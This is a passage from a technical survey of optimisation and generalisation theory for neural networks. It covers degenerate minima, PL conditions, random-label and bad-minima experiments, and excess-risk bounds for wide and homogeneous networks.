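The same happens in larger networks. Since R does not change with c, its derivative with respect to c is zero, so at every parameter setting

⟨w, ∂R/∂w⟩ − a ∂R/∂a = 0.

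If we differentiate this identity with respect to the parameters and set the gradient to zero, as it is at a minimum, we find that the Hessian maps the direction (−a, w) to zero. Each hidden unit with nonzero weights therefore contributes a zero eigenvalue at every minimum where the Hessian exists. This holds for the population risk and the empirical risk, whatever the data. In the previous section's network, which has 121 parameters and ten hidden units, at least ten eigenvalues are zero.

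Local strong convexity therefore fails for ReLU networks that train all their layers. The boundary condition of Yi and colleagues fails too. Since c can be as large as we like, the curve of minima leaves any bounded parameter set, and the gradient is zero where the curve crosses the boundary.

Fixing a at 1 leaves the risk (w − 1)^2/2, which is strongly convex. Weight decay also helps in this example. If we add the penalty (ν/2)(a^2 + w^2) with a small ν, the minimum with positive weights is at a = w = √(1 − ν), and the curvature in the formerly flat direction is 2ν. For ν = 0.001 this gives λ = 0.002, so a bound that contains 1/λ^4 has a factor of about 6 × 10^10.

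### Networks with more units than they need

A student with more units than its teacher has additional flat directions. If two student units have weight vectors αv_1 and (1 − α)v_1, their outputs sum to relu(v_1·x) for every α between 0 and 1. The global minima therefore include a line segment.

Weight decay does not remove this freedom when the output weights are trained as well. We can replace a unit (a, w) with two units (√α a, √α w) and (√(1−α) a, √(1−α) w). This changes neither the function nor the sum of squared weights.

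Safran and colleagues prove that a single extra unit is enough to destroy local convexity. Near every global minimum at which the risk is twice differentiable, there are points where it curves downwards in some direction. The PL condition fails there too, even locally. A teacher with one unit v and a student with two units shows why. Let u be a unit vector perpendicular to v, and take

w_1 = v/2 + εu and w_2 = v/2 − εu.

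The two changes cancel unless v·x is so close to zero that only one of the student units is active. This happens with probability of order ε, and the error is then of order ε. For small ε, the risk is about 4ε^3/(3π) and the distance to the nearest global minimum is √2 ε, so the risk grows with the cube of the distance, which violates quadratic growth. Half the squared gradient norm is of order ε^4, about 0.95ε times the risk, so no positive PL constant works near the minimum.

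Safran and colleagues show that, when each teacher unit is split equally into copies, the risk curves upwards along most directions away from the minimum. The exceptions are directions in which the changes to the copies of each teacher unit cancel. They conjecture that a slightly stronger version of this property holds and support the conjecture with experiments. If it is true, they prove, gradient descent with small random perturbations converges from a nearby start.

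Yi and colleagues say they do not consider minima that form a continuous set. Yet they cite overparameterised networks as an important case where the empirical risk has no spurious minima, which their 1/n rate requires. The rate also requires nondegenerate population minima, which these networks generally lack. They cite, among other works, Kawaguchi's 2016 analysis of deep linear networks, which have no activation function between layers. Multiplying one layer of such a network by c and dividing the next by c leaves its output unchanged, so all its minima are degenerate.

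The same symmetry limits an early attempt to match stationary points in deep networks. Zhou and Feng (2017), in *The Landscape of Deep Learning Algorithms*, match the nondegenerate stationary points of the empirical and population risks for linear and sigmoid networks. They note that Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz's results do not apply to deep learning because the losses have degenerate saddle points. But their matching theorem covers no minima of a linear network with at least two layers, because the symmetry makes those minima degenerate too.

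### More parameters than training examples

Having fewer examples than parameters flattens the empirical risk further. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, treat fitting n examples as solving n equations in d unknown parameters. If d exceeds n, the solutions typically form a surface of dimension d − n, and the Hessian of the squared loss has at least d − n zero eigenvalues at each solution.

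The surface of minima is generally curved, so the loss is not locally convex there, because the minimisers of a convex function form a convex set. In the one-unit example, the curvature in the direction (1, −1) at a = w = s is 1 − s^2, which is zero at a = w = 1 and already negative at a = w = 1.01.

A network with several outputs has one equation for each output on each example. In the experiment described earlier, LeNet-5 had more parameters than training images, but its ten outputs per image gave 500,000 equations, so it was not overparameterised by this count.

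Having fewer examples than parameters does not by itself make the population risk flat, as we saw earlier for linear regression with d > n.

### Measured curvature

The Hessian of a model with 150 million parameters has more than 10^16 entries, so instead of computing it in full, researchers estimate its eigenvalues with the Lanczos method, which needs only products of the Hessian with vectors. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) used unusually many Lanczos steps on a language model of this size, trained on 3 billion tokens, and resolved eigenvalues over six orders of magnitude.

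The spectrum often split into two parts. The large eigenvalues came mostly from the layer that turns the model's internal state into predictions over the vocabulary, and their number depended on the vocabulary size. The rest formed a power-law tail with an exponent of about 1 that looked the same at all the batch sizes tested. Earlier measurements on image classifiers had found a bulk of eigenvalues and a few larger outliers, roughly one per class.

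Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, extended such measurements to open models with up to 100 billion parameters. They approximate each Hessian product from two gradients at slightly shifted parameters. Typical errors are about 10^(−5) in 32-bit arithmetic and 10^(−2) in 16-bit bfloat16, so very small eigenvalues are hard to distinguish from zero. Meterez and colleagues also point out that Granziol and Juarev used only about 10 to 20 Lanczos steps, which gives poor resolution in the tail.

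Neither measurement can prove that an eigenvalue is exactly zero. Very small eigenvalues are almost as much of a problem for the theorem of Yi and colleagues as zero eigenvalues. If the curvature at a population minimum ranged over six orders of magnitude, λ/L_1 would be at most 10^(−6), and their published threshold would be about 10^15 examples per parameter. The model of Meterez and colleagues had 20 tokens per parameter.

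These measurements describe the points that training reaches, which may not be minima. Meterez and colleagues found that training mostly ran close to instability, where a higher learning rate or a smaller batch could make a linearised version of training diverge. Even so, a convex quadratic model fitted at 90% of training predicted the fall in loss to within 10% for most or all of the remaining steps, though one fitted at 30% was accurate for at most 0.3% of the full training budget.

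### A local PL condition

Overparameterised networks are not even locally convex, so Liu and colleagues propose analysing them with a local version of the PL condition. For a loss whose lowest value is zero, this version requires the PL inequality only in some region, usually a ball around the starting point. *Fit without fear* (2021) points out that this condition allows a curved set of minimisers. In the one-unit example, half the squared gradient norm equals the risk times a^2 + w^2, so the condition holds with μ = 1 wherever a^2 + w^2 ≥ 1, even where the risk curves downwards. It fails at a = w = 0, where the gradient is zero but the risk is 1/2.

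PL is often hard to verify. Karimi and colleagues know of no simple test for it, and the sum of two PL functions need not be PL. For squared loss, Liu and colleagues give a sufficient condition in terms of first derivatives. Let J be the n × d matrix whose rows are the gradients of the network's output on the training examples, let e be the vector of errors, and let κ be the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel JJ^T. Then R_S = ‖e‖^2/(2n), its gradient is J^T e/n, and

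½‖∇R_S‖^2 = e^T JJ^T e/(2n^2) ≥ (κ/n) R_S.

So PL holds with μ = κ/n wherever κ is positive. Liu and colleagues use the sum of the losses instead of their average, so their constant is κ. A positive κ means that the network can change its output on any one training example without changing the others, to first order. This requires at least as many parameters as examples.

Liu and colleagues prove that κ stays positive in a ball of radius r around a random starting point if the network is wide enough. With h hidden layers, the width must be at least of order n r^(6h+2), ignoring logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on κ. For three hidden layers, doubling the radius multiplies this width by 2^20, or about a million. The proof assumes smooth activations, but they expect the result to hold for ReLU too. If the ball is large enough relative to the initial error, it contains an exact solution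 and the error of gradient descent shrinks geometrically, with a similar guarantee for SGD.

For models that cannot fit all their data, they suggest requiring the inequality only where the loss is above some threshold. Gradient descent then still reaches that threshold quickly.

*Optimal Asymptotic Rates for (Stochastic) Gradient Descent under the Local PL-Condition* (Kassing and Kruse, May 2026) proves that degenerate minima need not slow training down. If a twice differentiable risk satisfies PL near a minimum, gradient descent eventually converges as fast as on a strongly convex quadratic with the same μ and smoothness constant β. For β/μ = 100, the usual PL argument guarantees that the excess loss falls by 1% per step. The new result gives about 4% with the best step size, so reducing the excess loss a thousandfold takes about 170 steps instead of 690.

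The proof uses Rebjock and Boumal's result that, under local PL, the minima form a smooth surface, and the Hessian is zero along it and at least μ in every perpendicular direction. In those directions, the risk behaves like a strongly convex quadratic. Movement along the surface has a negligible effect on the convergence rate.

The same rate comparison holds for SGD if its gradient noise vanishes at the minima, as it does when the model fits every example exactly. The theorem applies only once the algorithm is close to such a minimum. If the noise does not vanish and the step size shrinks, SGD already converges at the rate 1/t under PL, and the argument could improve only the constant.

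### Why fast training does not bound the excess risk

Fast convergence controls only the optimisation error. Kassing and Kruse say explicitly that they ignore the difference between the empirical and the population risk.

The stability results for PL do not fill this gap. Under global PL, the expected excess risk of ERM is at most L^2/(μn), where L is the Lipschitz constant of the loss. The tangent kernel gives μ = κ/n, so the bound becomes L^2/κ and loses the factor 1/n.

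The resulting bound is never informative. Suppose the gradient of the network's output has length at most G and the errors are at most s. The squared loss then has Lipschitz constant L = sG. The eigenvalues of the tangent kernel average to at most G^2, so the smallest, κ, is also at most G^2. The bound L^2/κ is therefore at least s^2, but no example can have a loss above s^2/2.

A linear model can fit its training sample perfectly and still have positive excess risk. Suppose the input is (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, the target is always 1, and the model predicts w·x. If the training sample contains only the input (1, 0), gradient descent quickly brings w_1 to 1 and leaves w_2 where it started. The empirical risk satisfies PL with μ = 1 and falls to zero, but if w_2 started at 0, the excess risk is 1/4.

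The flat direction along w_2 differs from the one created by rescaling. All points on the curve aw = 1 represent the same function, so it does not matter where on the curve training ends. Points along w_2 give the same predictions on the training data but different predictions on new inputs, so an excess-risk bound must account for which minimiser the algorithm selects.

A local PL condition on the population risk R would help more. Near a set of minima, R would exceed its local minimum value by at most ‖∇R‖^2/(2μ), even if the set is continuous. But the population risk averages over all inputs, so the tangent-kernel argument for a finite sample does not apply. For ReLU students with more units than the teacher, Safran and colleagues prove that local PL fails for the population risk.

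### Where spurious minima are absent or present

Zhou and Feng summarise three early results that exclude spurious minima of the empirical risk:

- Kawaguchi proved that every local minimum is global in deep linear networks with squared loss.
- Soudry and a co-author proved that the training error is zero at every local minimum of a leaky ReLU network with one output, if the product of the widths of its last two layers exceeds n. (A leaky ReLU has a small slope for negative inputs instead of a slope of zero.)
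- Nguyen and a co-author proved that almost all local minima are global for squared loss and analytic activations, if one hidden layer has more than n units and the layers after it do not get wider.

Soudry's width condition is easier to meet than Nguyen's. Two layers of 1,000 units satisfy it for almost a million examples, while Nguyen's would need a layer of a million units for the same data.

An algorithm may still fail to reach a minimum. Kawaguchi also proved that deep linear networks have degenerate saddle points, where algorithms that rely on downward curvature may get stuck. *Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness* (Mu and Klabjan, 2026) covers networks of any width with smooth activations, but guarantees only that the gradient becomes small. After T steps with suitable step sizes, its bound on the smallest squared gradient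 norm so far is of order T^(−1/2) for two layers and T^(−1/10) for ten. Reducing this bound tenfold takes 100 times as many steps with two layers and 10 billion times as many with ten. The parameters may also grow without limit, so that training approaches a stationary point only at infinity.

Some small networks have spurious minima. Charles and Papailiopoulos's network with a single weight has one, and so do student networks with as many units as their teacher. In Safran and Shamir's experiments, gradient descent ended in spurious minima much less often when the student had one extra unit, and never when it had two extra units and at most 20 units in total.

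Safran and colleagues explain part of this effect. Their theorem covers spurious minima of a student with at most k units whose weight vectors have total length at most k. They prove that splitting at least one of these units into two parallel units can turn the minimum into a saddle point. All the minima in their experiments met the length condition, and splitting any of their units would have produced a saddle. Global minima remain global however we split their units. The theorem does not rule out spurious minima that appear only in the wider network.

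For Gaussian inputs, the population risk of a single ReLU unit trained to match another has no degenerate or spurious minima. The risk has curvature 1/2 in every direction at the global minimum, and its only other stationary point is a saddle at the origin, where it has a kink. If we also train the unit's output weight, the minimum becomes degenerate.

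## Networks that fit the training data and predict badly

The linear model in the previous section fitted its training sample perfectly but still had excess risk. Experiments with image classifiers show how large this effect can be in neural networks. We can use the results of these experiments to test any theorem that covers every algorithm that reaches a minimum.

### Random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced the labels of two image datasets with random ones and trained standard networks without changing the training settings. One dataset was CIFAR10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, so guessing gives 10% accuracy. The table shows results for four networks trained without explicit regularisation, all of which reached 100% training accuracy with the true labels.

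| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

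On ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images and 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels. Training on random labels took longer than training on true ones by only a small constant factor.

Networks that fit random labels have a huge generalisation gap but no excess risk when measured by error rate, because with ten random labels every classifier is wrong on 90% of new examples. They do have excess risk when measured by cross-entropy, the training loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. Giving every class a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of log 10 ≈ 2.3, while giving one class a probability of 0.99 gives an average loss of about 6.1.

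The gap alone rules out some explanations of why networks generalise. Uniform stability, as Hardt and colleagues define it, covers all possible samples, including those with random labels. Since ε bounds the expected gap, the small Inception network's gap of 90 percentage points on random labels implies that ε is about 0.9 or more. The same ε applies when the labels are true and the gap is only 14 points. The definition used by Yi and colleagues avoids this problem because it averages over samples from the actual distribution.

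*Memorization in image classification* (2026) reports that networks that memorise the same random labels disagree substantially on unseen images when they start from different initialisations. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) repeats the experiment with three kinds of network and reports that the inner weight matrices have low rank after training on true labels and much higher rank after training on random ones.

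### Two fits to the same labels

*Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas, 2019) compares minima of the same empirical risk by changing only the starting point. The random-label experiment does not make this comparison, because changing the labels changes the empirical risk.

To construct a bad starting point, they made several copies of each training image, set a random subset of pixels to zero in each copy and gave every copy a random label. They trained a network on these copies with plain SGD until it fitted them or training converged. They then trained it on the original images with their true labels. The first stage doesn't use the true labels, so it does not steer the network towards a known bad solution.

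The experiments used four architectures (VGG16, ResNet18, ResNet50 and DenseNet40) on CIFAR10, CIFAR100, CINIC10 and a reduced version of ImageNet. From either start, plain SGD fitted the true labels perfectly in nearly every case. But the bad start reduced test accuracy by up to 40 percentage points on CIFAR100, though the drop was smaller for DenseNet40. The table gives average test accuracies over five runs for ResNet18 on CIFAR10, where training accuracy was at least 99.99% throughout.

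| Added to plain SGD | Random start | Start from random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| ℓ2 penalty | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| Momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| Data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| All three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that explicit regularisation matters far more than researchers had thought. Zhang and colleagues had concluded that it was not necessary for good generalisation, since removing weight decay and random cropping lowered their small Inception network's test accuracy by only about 3 points. The two findings are compatible because Zhang's networks all started from ordinary random weights. Regularisation adds about 10 points to ResNet18's test accuracy from a random start and 39 from the bad start.

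The momentum row is the most informative here because momentum, unlike an ℓ2 penalty or data augmentation (random crops and flips), does not change the function that training minimises. The models with 56.0% and 89.0% accuracy were therefore trained on the same empirical risk from the same kind of starting point, and only the algorithm differed. Part of the effect may be due to step size, since a momentum parameter of 0.9 makes the effective steps about ten times larger.

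Plain SGD stayed close to the bad start, moving about 0.2 times the length of the final weight vector, compared with 0.95 from a random start. With all three additions the ratio was 12.4, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that training escapes to a distant region. But a ratio of 12.4 requires a starting weight vector at least 11.4 times as long as the final one, so much of the movement came from the weights shrinking.

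*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that pretraining on random labels can help or hurt when the later training uses different images.

### Why no bound can cover every fit

ResNet18 can reach 95.3% test accuracy, so the model with 56.0% has an excess error of at least 39 percentage points, apart from a small sampling error in the test. A bound on excess error that uses only the fact that the model fits the sample covers both models, so it must be at least 0.39 to be valid.

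The theorem of Yi and colleagues is meant to apply to any proper algorithm. Pretraining on random labels and then running SGD counts as one algorithm, because the combined procedure maps a sample to parameters. The theorem's term for ending in a poor empirical minimum does not explain the bad predictions, because the networks trained with and without this pretraining both fit the training data. A network that classifies every training example correctly need not be at a minimum, however, since scaling up its outputs can usually lower its cross-entropy further.

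This is consistent with the theorem, because at least one assumption fails, the sample is too small, or the bound is too large to be informative. Here the first two explanations apply. The minima are degenerate because batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's inputs to a standard range, makes the network's output independent of the length of many weight vectors. The sample is also far too small. ResNet18 has about 11 million parameters, so even the most favourable threshold, 1,170 examples per parameter, would require about 13 billion images.

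The sample size is a more likely cause than the flat directions. Fixing the length of each weight vector would remove the flat directions, but the good and bad models would both still exist, with the same accuracies. Enough data would exclude the bad model even if the minima were degenerate, because the √(d/n) baseline does not depend on curvature. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that baseline rules out a gap of 0.44 between training and test error once there are more than about five examples per parameter.

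An experiment on handwritten digits supports this explanation. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, trained networks on 1%, 10% and 100% of the 60,000 training images in the MNIST dataset. All three networks have a low loss on the smallest sample, but only the one trained on all the images is near a minimum of the loss on the full dataset. The minima that the other two reached disappear when more images are added to the sample.

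### Longer training

Yi and colleagues motivate their theorem partly with the observation that longer training can improve performance. They cite Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry's *Train longer, generalize better* (2017), a study of why networks trained with large batches tend to predict less well.

Increasing the batch from 128 to 4,096 images reduced a 44-layer ResNet's accuracy on held-out CIFAR10 images from 92.8% to 86.1%. With the same number of passes through the data, the larger batch allows 1/32 as many updates. Multiplying the learning rate by √32 ≈ 5.7 raised the accuracy to 89.3%, and computing the batch-normalisation statistics on groups of 128 images raised it to 90.5%. Training 32 times longer, which restored the original number of updates, gave 93.1%. Hoffer and colleagues also found that continuing at the initial high learning rate improved the final model even after the validation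 error stopped falling.

These results are evidence against bounds that grow with training time. But they also show that accuracy depends on the learning rate and the number of updates, neither of which affects the bound of Yi and colleagues once training has converged.

Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR10 from random weights of different sizes, without adversarial pretraining. With a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128, SGD reached over 99.5% training accuracy from every start, but test accuracy fell from 85.0% for the smallest initial weights to 58.6% for the largest. Extending training from 300 to 5,000 epochs (passes through the data) barely changed this spread.

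Other training methods largely removed the effect. The spread was about 4 to 5 points with Adam, AdamW and Muon, which adapt their steps to past gradients. It was 0.3 points with SGD at a learning rate of 0.01 and an ℓ2 penalty. A standard recipe with momentum, weight decay and data augmentation eliminated the spread and gave 94.2% accuracy.

The one-unit network from the previous section shows why the step size matters. Its risk is (aw − 1)^2/2. A gradient step of size α multiplies a^2 − w^2 by 1 − α^2e^2, where e = aw − 1 is the error. With very small steps, a^2 − w^2 hardly changes, so the starting values of a and w determine where on the curve aw = 1 training ends. Once the error is zero, further training changes nothing. Adding a penalty (ν/2)(a^2 + w^2) shrinks a^2 − w^2 by a further fraction of about 2αν per step, even after the network has fitted the data.

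For SGD without a penalty, Das and colleagues measure training by the sum of α^2/b over all updates, where b is the batch size. At b = 128 and α = 0.001, this sum is only 0.012 after 5,000 epochs, and reaching 4.7 would take about 1.9 million epochs. At b = 16 and α = 0.01, the sum reaches 4.7 after 300 epochs, and the spread is 9.7 points, compared with 22.8 at α = 0.001.

The same measure fits the results of Hoffer and colleagues, where accuracy rises with the sum. Relative to small-batch training, the sum is 1/1,024 for the large batch with an unchanged learning rate, 1/32 with the higher rate, and 1 with the higher rate and the same number of updates as small-batch training. Das and colleagues present the measure as a way to organise their experiments, not as a theorem about deep networks.

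### How rare are the bad fits?

One might object that nobody trains a network on random labels before using the true ones, and that ordinary training rarely finds such bad minima. Liu and colleagues' ResNet18 runs from random starts varied by only about 0.2 points.

A theorem could use this fact by averaging over the algorithm's random choices. If training has probability q of reaching a fit with an excess error of 0.39, that fit contributes 0.39q to the expected excess error. Keeping this contribution below one percentage point requires q to be below 2.6%. Five good runs out of five don't establish this, because at 95% confidence they are consistent with any q up to 45%. A proof would have to derive an upper bound on q from the distribution of the starting weights, the step sizes, the batch size and any regularisation.

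One proposed reason for a small q is that bad minima occupy little space. To test this, Fan and colleagues trained networks on correctly labelled images plus some mislabelled ones, then measured how far they could move the weights in 500 random directions before the loss on the correct images exceeded 0.1. The basins of these networks were usually much smaller than those from ordinary training. In a million dimensions, a 1% difference in radius changes the volume by a factor of more than 10^4,000.

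A larger basin does not imply better predictions. A network trained on all 60,000 MNIST images also fits any 60 of them, and its test accuracy is 97.7%, compared with 67.5% for a network trained on only those 60. The more accurate network nevertheless has the smaller basin when the loss is measured on those 60 images. Basin volume may therefore help predict which minimum training finds without indicating how accurate the resulting network is on new data.

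In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) estimated the test accuracy of a typical network that fits its training data perfectly. They studied networks whose weights are all 1 or −1, and used a sampling method from statistical physics to estimate how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy. The table shows test accuracies on MNIST for a network with 75,958 weights.

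| Training images | Typical perfect fit | Gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |

With more data, the typical fit predicts better and the advantage of gradient training shrinks, as in most of the other comparisons. With 30 images, volume alone cannot explain the success of gradient training, because most networks that fit the images perfectly predict badly. The networks tested are small and have binary weights, so the numbers may not carry over to ordinary networks.

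Pakman and colleagues also describe how volume can enter a bound. Suppose we draw weights at random until the network fits all n training examples, and let p be the probability that a single draw gives a network that is right on every possible example. A network with an error rate above x fits n independent examples with probability at most (1 − x)^n, which is at most e^(−xn). Among random perfect fits, the expected share with an error rate above x is therefore at most

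e^(−xn)/p.

Let p be the fraction of weight settings that are correct, and n the number of training examples. The share of random fits with an error rate above x is small once x is well above log(1/p)/n, regardless of the number of parameters. If only one setting of the 75,958 binary weights were correct, log(1/p) would be about 52,650, and the bound would be useless at n = 600. But if p were 10^(−50), about 99% of random fits would have an error rate below 20%. The value of p depends on both the architecture and the task.

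SGD does not draw weights at random, so this argument needs another step to cover it. If SGD reached any set of perfect fits with probability at most C times the set's share of the volume, the bound would grow by a factor of C, which adds only log(C)/n to the error rate. We cannot assume a moderate C for all proper algorithms, because starting from random labels reliably leads to a bad fit.

Restricting a standard bound to the models that an algorithm produces may still leave the bound too loose to be useful. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) constructed examples in which every classifier that gradient descent returns has a test error below some small ε. Uniform convergence over only these classifiers still gives a bound above 1 − ε, because a classifier trained on one sample can be wrong on nearly all of another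 sample while being right on almost all new data. The bound must cover that classifier paired with that second sample, even though gradient descent would never return the classifier when trained on it.

A bound for overparameterised networks therefore has to relate the selected model to the sample it was trained on, and generally has to use information about the data as well. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) proves that, for overparameterised models, any bound that ignores both the algorithm and the distribution is far from tight for a large fraction of algorithm-distribution pairs. Bounds that depend only on the algorithm face a trade-off between how well the algorithm learns and how accurately the bound can estimate its performance, while bounds that depend on both the algorithm and the distribution can be tight.

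## Bounds for particular networks and training methods

One way to use information about the algorithm is to analyze gradient descent that starts from random weights and stops before they have moved far. If the network is wide enough, the empirical risk is almost convex along this path, so the analysis does not have to consider which of several basins training ends up in. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves excess-risk bounds this way for deep ReLU networks, and *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does the same for smooth activations such as tanh.

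### Wide networks close to their starting point

A network with one hidden layer shows where the near-convexity comes from. Let

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ a_r φ(w_r·x),

where m is the width, each output weight a_r stays fixed at 1 or −1, inputs have length 1, and the activation φ has a second derivative between −1 and 1. No second derivative of f mixes the weights of two units. The Hessian of f therefore splits into m blocks, and its eigenvalues all lie between −1/√m and 1/√m. With the loss (f(x) − y)^2/2, the Hessian of the empirical risk is

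(1/n) Σ ∇f(x_i)∇f(x_i)^T + (1/n) Σ (f(x_i) − y_i)∇^2f(x_i).

The sum of gradient products has no negative eigenvalue, and the other sum has no eigenvalue below −1/√m times the average absolute error, where m is the number of units. With a million units and an average error of 1, the risk curves downwards by at most 0.001 in any direction.

The weights also stay close to where they started. Both papers pair up the units so that the network initially outputs zero, and the labels lie between −1 and 1, so the initial risk is at most 1/2. If each step of size α lowers the risk by at least α/2 times the squared gradient norm, then T steps move the weights by at most √(αT) in total, whatever the width. Over such a short distance, a wide network is nearly equal to its linear approximation at the starting weights. Gradient descent on that approximation is a kernel method, because the data affect its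 predictions only through the tangent kernel ⟨∇f(x), ∇f(x')⟩. As the width grows, this kernel approaches a function K that does not depend on the random starting weights.

Zhou and colleagues review stability proofs for networks with one hidden layer. These proofs use the same near-convexity. When two SGD runs take a step on a shared example, the distance between them grows by a factor of at most about 1 + α/√m, whereas Hardt and colleagues had to allow a factor of 1 + αβ. Once m exceeds about (αT)^2, these factors no longer compound exponentially, and the resulting excess risk is of order 1/√n.

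For deeper networks, Zhou and colleagues split the excess risk into four errors:

1. the difference between the network and its linear approximation
2. the difference between that approximation and gradient descent with the tangent kernel of the finite network
3. the difference between using the finite network's kernel and using K
4. the difference between gradient descent with K and the best possible predictor, E[y|x].

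The first three shrink as the width m grows. For smooth activations, their squares fall like 1/m, with a factor that grows exponentially with the number of layers L. In the ReLU proof, the squares fall only like m^(−1/3) because ReLU units can switch on or off abruptly, but the factor is polynomial in L.

The fourth error does not depend on the width. Let λ_1 ≥ λ_2 ≥ … be the eigenvalues of K under the input distribution. Two numbers describe the problem. The capacity γ, between 0 and 1, limits how slowly the eigenvalues fall: roughly like i^(−1/γ) or faster. The value γ = 1 is always allowed. The smoothness s measures how strongly the target concentrates on eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues: if c_i is its coefficient on eigenfunction i, the sum of c_i^2/λ_i^(2s) must be finite. After T steps of size α, the excess risk is at most of order

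(αT)^γ/n + (αT)^(−2s),

up to logarithms and smaller terms. Longer training learns more of the target but also fits more noise. The two terms balance when αT = n^(1/(2s+γ)), and the excess risk is then of order n^(−2s/(2s+γ)), provided 2s + γ > 1. This is the minimax rate, meaning that no method has a better worst-case rate over all problems with the same s and γ.

The table shows the case s = 1/2 and γ = 1, where the excess risk is of order 1/√n. Here p is the number of inputs, C is a constant that depends on the activation, and the widths omit logarithms.

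| | Smooth, GD | Smooth, SGD | ReLU, GD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step size | constant | 1/√n | constant |
| Number of steps | √n | n | √n |
| Width of each layer, for large n | C^L p n^(5/2) | C^L p n^3 | L^14 n^(15/2) |
| Width at n = 10,000, L = 3, p = 10, ignoring constants and C^L | 10^11 | 10^13 | 5 × 10^36 |

No network in use comes near these widths. The theorems for gradient descent also require a minimum number of training examples. At 99% confidence and with the same s and γ, they require about 2 billion for smooth activations and 700 billion for ReLU.

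In practice, the kernel approximation is useful at far smaller widths. Zhou and colleagues trained smooth networks with 64 to 512 units per layer on a simple target with five inputs. As width increased, the networks' predictions and test error got closer to those of gradient descent with K.

The rate can be slow when the input dimension p is large. For one hidden layer of ReLU units and inputs spread evenly over a sphere, the eigenvalues fall like i^(−p/(p−1)), so γ = (p − 1)/p. A target with r derivatives then has s = r/p at best, which gives a rate of n^(−2r/(2r+p−1)). With two derivatives and the dimensions of the MNIST dataset (p = 784 and n = 60,000), this rate is 0.95, whereas always predicting zero has an excess risk of at most 0.5.

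These theorems bound the risk of gradient descent stopped after about √n steps, whether or not it is near a minimum. They do not cover local minima in general, and they do not extend to points far from the start. The rate is optimal only for the class of targets that s and γ describe. For the teacher networks of Akiyama and Suzuki, a student network whose units move to match the teacher's has a 1/n rate, which no kernel method can achieve. Zhou and colleagues list training with substantial feature learning of this sort as an open problem.

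### Homogeneous networks

*Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Ma, Sui and colleagues, 2026) allows the weights to move far from their starting values but restricts the architecture and the loss. It addresses a limitation of Hardt and colleagues' stability bound, which requires step sizes that shrink like 1/t when the loss is nonconvex.

A network Φ is homogeneous of degree H if multiplying all its weights w by a positive number c multiplies its output by c^H, as in a ReLU network with H layers and no biases. Ma and colleagues also allow any number of earlier layers that divide their weights by their length, so a deep network can have degree 3. In classification with labels y = 1 and y = −1, the sign of Φ determines the prediction, so the prediction depends only on the direction v = w/‖w‖. Their main theorem uses the loss max(0, −yΦ), which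 is also homogeneous.

The gradient of this loss at w is ‖w‖^(H−1) times its gradient at v. Dividing by ‖w‖ shows that a step of size α at w changes the direction as much as a step of size α‖w‖^(H−2) would at v. For H = 3, this effective step is α‖w‖.

The weights shrink during training because shorter weights reduce the loss. Suppose the average loss at v stays close to some ℓ > 0 and the steps are small. For H = 3, ‖w‖ then changes by about −3αℓ‖w‖^2 per step. If α = c/√t, this gives ‖w‖ ≈ 1/(6cℓ√t) and an effective step of about 1/(6ℓt), whatever c is. So although α shrinks only like 1/√t, the effective step on the sphere of directions shrinks like 1/t, as the stability proof requires. Unlike convexity, homogeneity does not keep steps on shared examples from driving two runs apart, but it shrinks the effective steps enough to limit how far the runs separate.

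If the actual steps already shrink like 1/t, the effective steps are only about 1/(3ℓt log t). With ℓ = 1, a million effective steps add up to roughly 0.9, compared with 2.3 when the actual steps are 1/√t. Under a PL condition on the sphere and further assumptions, Ma and colleagues prove that the training loss converges polynomially in T with 1/√t steps, but only like a power of log T with 1/t steps. In their experiment with ResNet18 on CIFAR10, 1/√t steps also gave faster training and better test accuracy.

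Their bound on the generalisation gap is a constant times T^(a/(a+1))/n, where

a = (4c_2/ℓ_min)(ℓ_max + β/H).

Here ℓ_min is the lowest population risk on the sphere, ℓ_max is the largest loss of any example there, and c_2 ≥ 1 depends on the steps. The exponent is often close to 1. Ma and colleagues illustrate their conditions with the loss (v_1^2 + 2v_2^2)^(3/2), for which ℓ_min = 1, ℓ_max ≈ 2.8 and β ≈ 17. With c_2 = 1, a ≈ 34. At n = 10,000, the bound is 0.92 after one pass over the data, although the true gap is zero because every example has the same loss. The bound tends to zero for any T that grows more slowly than n^(1+1/a), so the theorem covers more than one pass, but n^(1+1/a) is only 1.3 passes here.

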